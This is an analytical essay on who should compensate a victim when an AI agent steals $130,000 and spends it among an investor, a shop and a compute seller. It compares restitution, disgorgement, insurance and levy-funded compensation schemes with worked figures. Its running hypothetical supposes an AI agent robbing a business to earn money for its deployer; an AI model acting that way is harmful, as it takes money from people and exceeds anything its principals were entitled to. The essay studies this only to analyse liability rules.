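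The choice of baseline also matters for C. If C's machines would otherwise have stood idle, and running them cost $15,000 in electricity, C gained $25,000 on Caney's baseline. But C would have earned the same $25,000 if the agent had paid with its own honest earnings, so the profit came from an ordinary sale and not from the theft. If C had to give V the $40,000, C would have supplied its machines for nothing and paid $15,000 for the electricity, which would make it another innocent victim. C should owe nothing because it gave full value for the money.

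### Five ways to deal with V's loss

The table shows what would happen to V's $130,000 loss under five rules, if everyone could pay and legal costs were zero.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | V's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | $0 | $0 | $0 | $130,000 |
| Restitution, with a defence for money innocently spent | $40,000 | $0 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Beneficiaries give up all their gains | $60,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $45,000 |
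| The person who shares the agent's profits owes the full loss | $130,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A fund pays V | Only a contribution to the fund | Only a contribution, if any | Only a contribution to the fund | $0 |

The second rule, which is close to the English law of unjust enrichment, leaves A with a free holiday, while the third makes A pay for it.

The $25,000 in the third row may be too much to ask of B, because it is what the extra customers spent. If B paid $15,000 for stock and overtime to serve them, its profit from them was only $10,000. Taking the full $25,000 would leave B $15,000 worse off than if V had never closed. If B gave up only that profit, V would still be $60,000 short.

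Barry and Kirby think that each beneficiary should give up only the benefits that they themselves enjoy. In the case of climate change, living people need not pay for what their dead ancestors enjoyed, even if this leaves costs that nobody is responsible for. On this view, A need not cover the shortfall, and the other $40,000 that the agent spent on computing power does not add to A's debt.

The fourth rule resembles the old law of partnership. It compensates V in full, but $70,000 of A's payment is unrelated to what A gained, so benefit alone can't justify that part. It would need another reason, such as making people in A's position more careful.

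A fund could make each contributor's share small. If 10,000 people contributed equally, each would pay $13 to cover V's $130,000 loss. If the fund also took over V's claim and recovered the $40,000 from A, each share would fall to $9.

### Would A be more careful?

Suppose that before buying the claim, A could pay an expert $2,000 to vet the agent, and that this would reduce the chance of a loss like V's from 5% to 2%. The expected loss to victims would fall by $3,900, from $6,500 to $2,600. The vetting is therefore worth its cost, at least if we ignore what other people gain from the theft.

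Full liability gives A a reason to pay for the vetting, but A gains less from it than the $3,900 it saves victims. When the agent robs somebody, A pays $130,000 but also receives $60,000, so A loses $70,000. Cutting the chance of a robbery by three percentage points is therefore worth $2,100 to A, just enough to justify spending $2,000. If the vetting cost $3,000, A would probably skip it, even though it would still save victims more than it cost.

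If A only has to give up the $60,000, a theft leaves A no richer or poorer, so A has no financial reason to spend $2,000 on preventing one. Having no liability at all would be worse, because A could keep the money, and spending $2,000 to vet the agent would make a $60,000 windfall less likely.

Taking away gains deters people most when they are hoping for those gains. A deployer who might otherwise give an agent vague instructions and not ask where the money comes from has less reason to do so if they can't keep it. But a mere beneficiary wasn't seeking the gain, so there is much less behaviour to deter.

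Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A driver who is liable only for careless accidents has a reason to drive carefully, but not to drive less. Strict liability gives the driver a reason to do both, because the driver also pays for accidents that happen despite careful driving.

A's choice is of the second kind, because A can't make the agent safer and can only decide whether to invest in it. If the expert's report deters A but someone else buys the claim, V is in as much danger as before. A's caution protects V only if enough investors refuse that the deployer has to fix the agent or shut it down.

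Li and colleagues think that developers can usually reduce the risks from an AI system's design at the lowest cost, and that strict liability would encourage them to do so. Suppose a developer could spend $500 on a payment limit that cut the chance of a theft from 5% to 1%. The limit would save victims $5,200 on average, which is more than A's vetting would save, and it would cost a quarter as much. Li and colleagues would limit developers' strict liability to risks that they could predict. They would prefer to hold most people who operate AI systems liable only when at fault, because strict liability might discourage useful activities without preventing much harm.

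The usual argument for strict liability is that the person who pays has typically both created a risk and gained economically from the activity (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022, *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*). Someone who merely benefits has gained from the activity but did not create the risk.

### People who cannot pay

Full liability gives A much less reason to be careful if A isn't rich. Suppose A has $10,000 in savings as well as the $40,000 left from V's money. V could recover everything A has, but that $50,000 is only $10,000 more than V would get under the restitution rule.

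The prospect of losing $10,000 in savings would not have made A vet the agent. Vetting would have cost $2,000, and reducing the chance of that loss by three percentage points is worth only $300. A would need almost $67,000 of their own money at risk for vetting to be worthwhile.

Large companies can have the same problem. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to prevent the harm from getting worse. Weil proposes making companies pay punitive damages for "near misses", where an AI system does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure. These payments could cover harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurers could bear if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but they would cover much less if there were only ten.

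This is a good reason to charge a company more than the harm it has actually done, if the company decides which systems to release. It is not a reason to charge A more, because A had no part in that decision and the size of A's payment is a poor indicator of how dangerous the agent was.

### Gains that are hard to find

V is lucky that only two parties received the stolen money. Suppose the agent had instead divided A's $60,000 among 600 people, giving each $100. If identifying and pursuing each of them cost V $250, V would spend $150,000 to recover $60,000.

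A payment company that could reverse all 600 transfers at once would solve this problem, but it could not recover B's profit. V would need to see B's accounts and pay an expert to estimate what B would have sold in a normal month. If V's customers had gone to five different shops, V would need five estimates. In the table, V recovers more when beneficiaries must give up all their gains, but much of the extra money might go to experts and lawyers.

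### Investments that would have done no harm

Liability can also discourage investments that would never have hurt anyone. Suppose an investor expects to make $4,000 from a claim on an agent that has a 2% chance of causing a $130,000 loss. The expected liability is $2,600, so the investment is worthwhile on average. But a person with a modest income might refuse to take a 2% chance of losing their house, even though 98 out of 100 such investments would cause no loss.

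Weil answers a similar worry about developers by arguing that if the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and carry on. Liability would slow them down only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when we should want them to slow down. This argument is fairly convincing for a large developer, which can study the risk and spread the cost over millions of customers, but less so for a small investor who can do neither.

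Making investors give up only their gains would scare off fewer of them, because they could not owe more than they received. But this rule could discourage people like B. If B had to hand over all the profit from V's customers, B would have no reason to open late or hire extra staff, and some of those customers would have nowhere to shop.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can protect victims when defendants have no money. Suppose the law required deployers to insure their agents, and insurers charged exactly what they expected to pay out. The premium would be $6,500 for an unvetted agent and $2,600 for one vetted by an expert. Even a nearly broke deployer could save $3,900 on its premium by spending $2,000 on vetting.

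Insurance would reduce harm only if safer agents cost less to insure. If the premium were the same for every agent, deployers would have less reason to be careful than if they had no insurance, because the insurer would pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, like the insurance drivers must have, and suggest linking premiums to safety standards. For agents that handle money, a wallet provider could refuse to serve uninsured agents. If deployers had to pay for several years of insurance in advance, V would still have been covered after the company behind the agent dissolved.

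However, many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. Allen reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies. State regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. In July 2026, the organisation that writes standard wording for American policies confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

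Even the largest developers cannot buy enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, while it faces claims for billions. Its standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months. According to Allen, terms like these shift the remaining risk to smaller companies and consumers, who are often the least able to bear it.

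Insurers have good reasons for caution. They cannot easily check how their customers use AI. They also face the risk of many claims at once. An insurer can cover 10,000 houses in different towns because they will not all burn down in the same week, but a fault in one popular AI model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as they do for nuclear power. Allen replies that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while businesses use AI in millions of different processes. Allen would have the federal government cover part of the most catastrophic losses, as it does for terrorism. Weil objects to the nuclear model because American law caps what a nuclear operator can owe. A cap makes sense if the aim is to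 compensate victims, but it gives operators no financial reason to prevent harm above that amount.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues for requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, rather than requiring a little insurance from everybody. Trout would prefer that the developers use an insurer they own together, and would not let a company insure itself through its own subsidiary. Developers that shared an insurer would each have a reason to worry about the others' mistakes. Trout works for a company that insures AI and might profit from such a requirement, though the company did not fund the research.

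Trout also finds that insurers can do much less to improve safety when the possible losses are small. If so, compulsory insurance might compensate people like V without making agents much safer. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), concerns harms too large for any single victim or deployer to absorb or insure. Neither plan would cover a loss of $130,000, although it is easy to insure by comparison.

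### A fund paid for by those who profit

Compulsory insurance does not help victims when the operator never bought it and has disappeared. Many countries have funds for people injured by uninsured or hit-and-run drivers. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes a similar fund for AI, modelled on the schemes that protect bank deposits. The fund would pay when victims could not establish liability because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or when a lawsuit would be too complicated. AI companies would have to contribute in advance, and the riskier ones would pay more. Victims who accepted a payment would give up the right to sue.

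They also describe a proposal by Tracy Pearl that comes closer to making beneficiaries pay. Pearl would tax sales of self-driving cars to compensate people hurt by the cars. Buyers and sellers would both pay the tax, because both benefit from the technology.

A similar levy could apply to everyone who earns money from AI agents. A would pay because A holds a claim to an agent's earnings. C would pay because C sells computing power to agents, even though C owes V nothing personally. B runs an ordinary shop and would pay nothing, unless B also used agents. Payers would owe the levy for their share in a risky activity, whether or not they gained from any particular theft, so nobody would have to work out where V's customers had gone.

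A levy on beneficiaries would be affordable only if losses were rare. Suppose 100,000 people hold claims like A's and earn $5,000 a year each, or $500 million in total. If agents caused 50 losses like V's each year and the fund recovered nothing, it would need $6.5 million. A levy of 1.3%, or $65 per person, would raise that. But if all 100,000 agents were as dangerous as A's was before vetting, with a 5% chance of a theft each year, the levy would have to be $6,500 per person, more than they earned.

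A flat levy also gives contributors almost no reason to be careful. Even if A's $2,000 check reduced the fund's expected costs by $3,900, A's share of the saving would be about four cents. Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge that no-fault compensation can encourage carelessness, which is one reason they want contributions to depend on risk.

Basing the levy on profits does not solve this problem. At 1.3%, a very safe agent that earned $1 million would cost its owners $13,000, while a reckless one that earned $10,000 would cost only $130. A levy based on risk would prevent more harm, but the fund would need the same information that insurers are struggling to get.

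*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) suggests encouraging care by making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. That might work for a few large developers, whose engineers understand one another's systems, but it would not work for 100,000 small investors, most of whom have never met and could not tell a safe agent from a dangerous one.

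Funds can also be expensive to set up, and the public may learn less about what went wrong than it would from a trial. Their designers have to decide which harms to cover. Pearl's fund would pay only for injuries and deaths, so a similar fund for AI agents would give V nothing.
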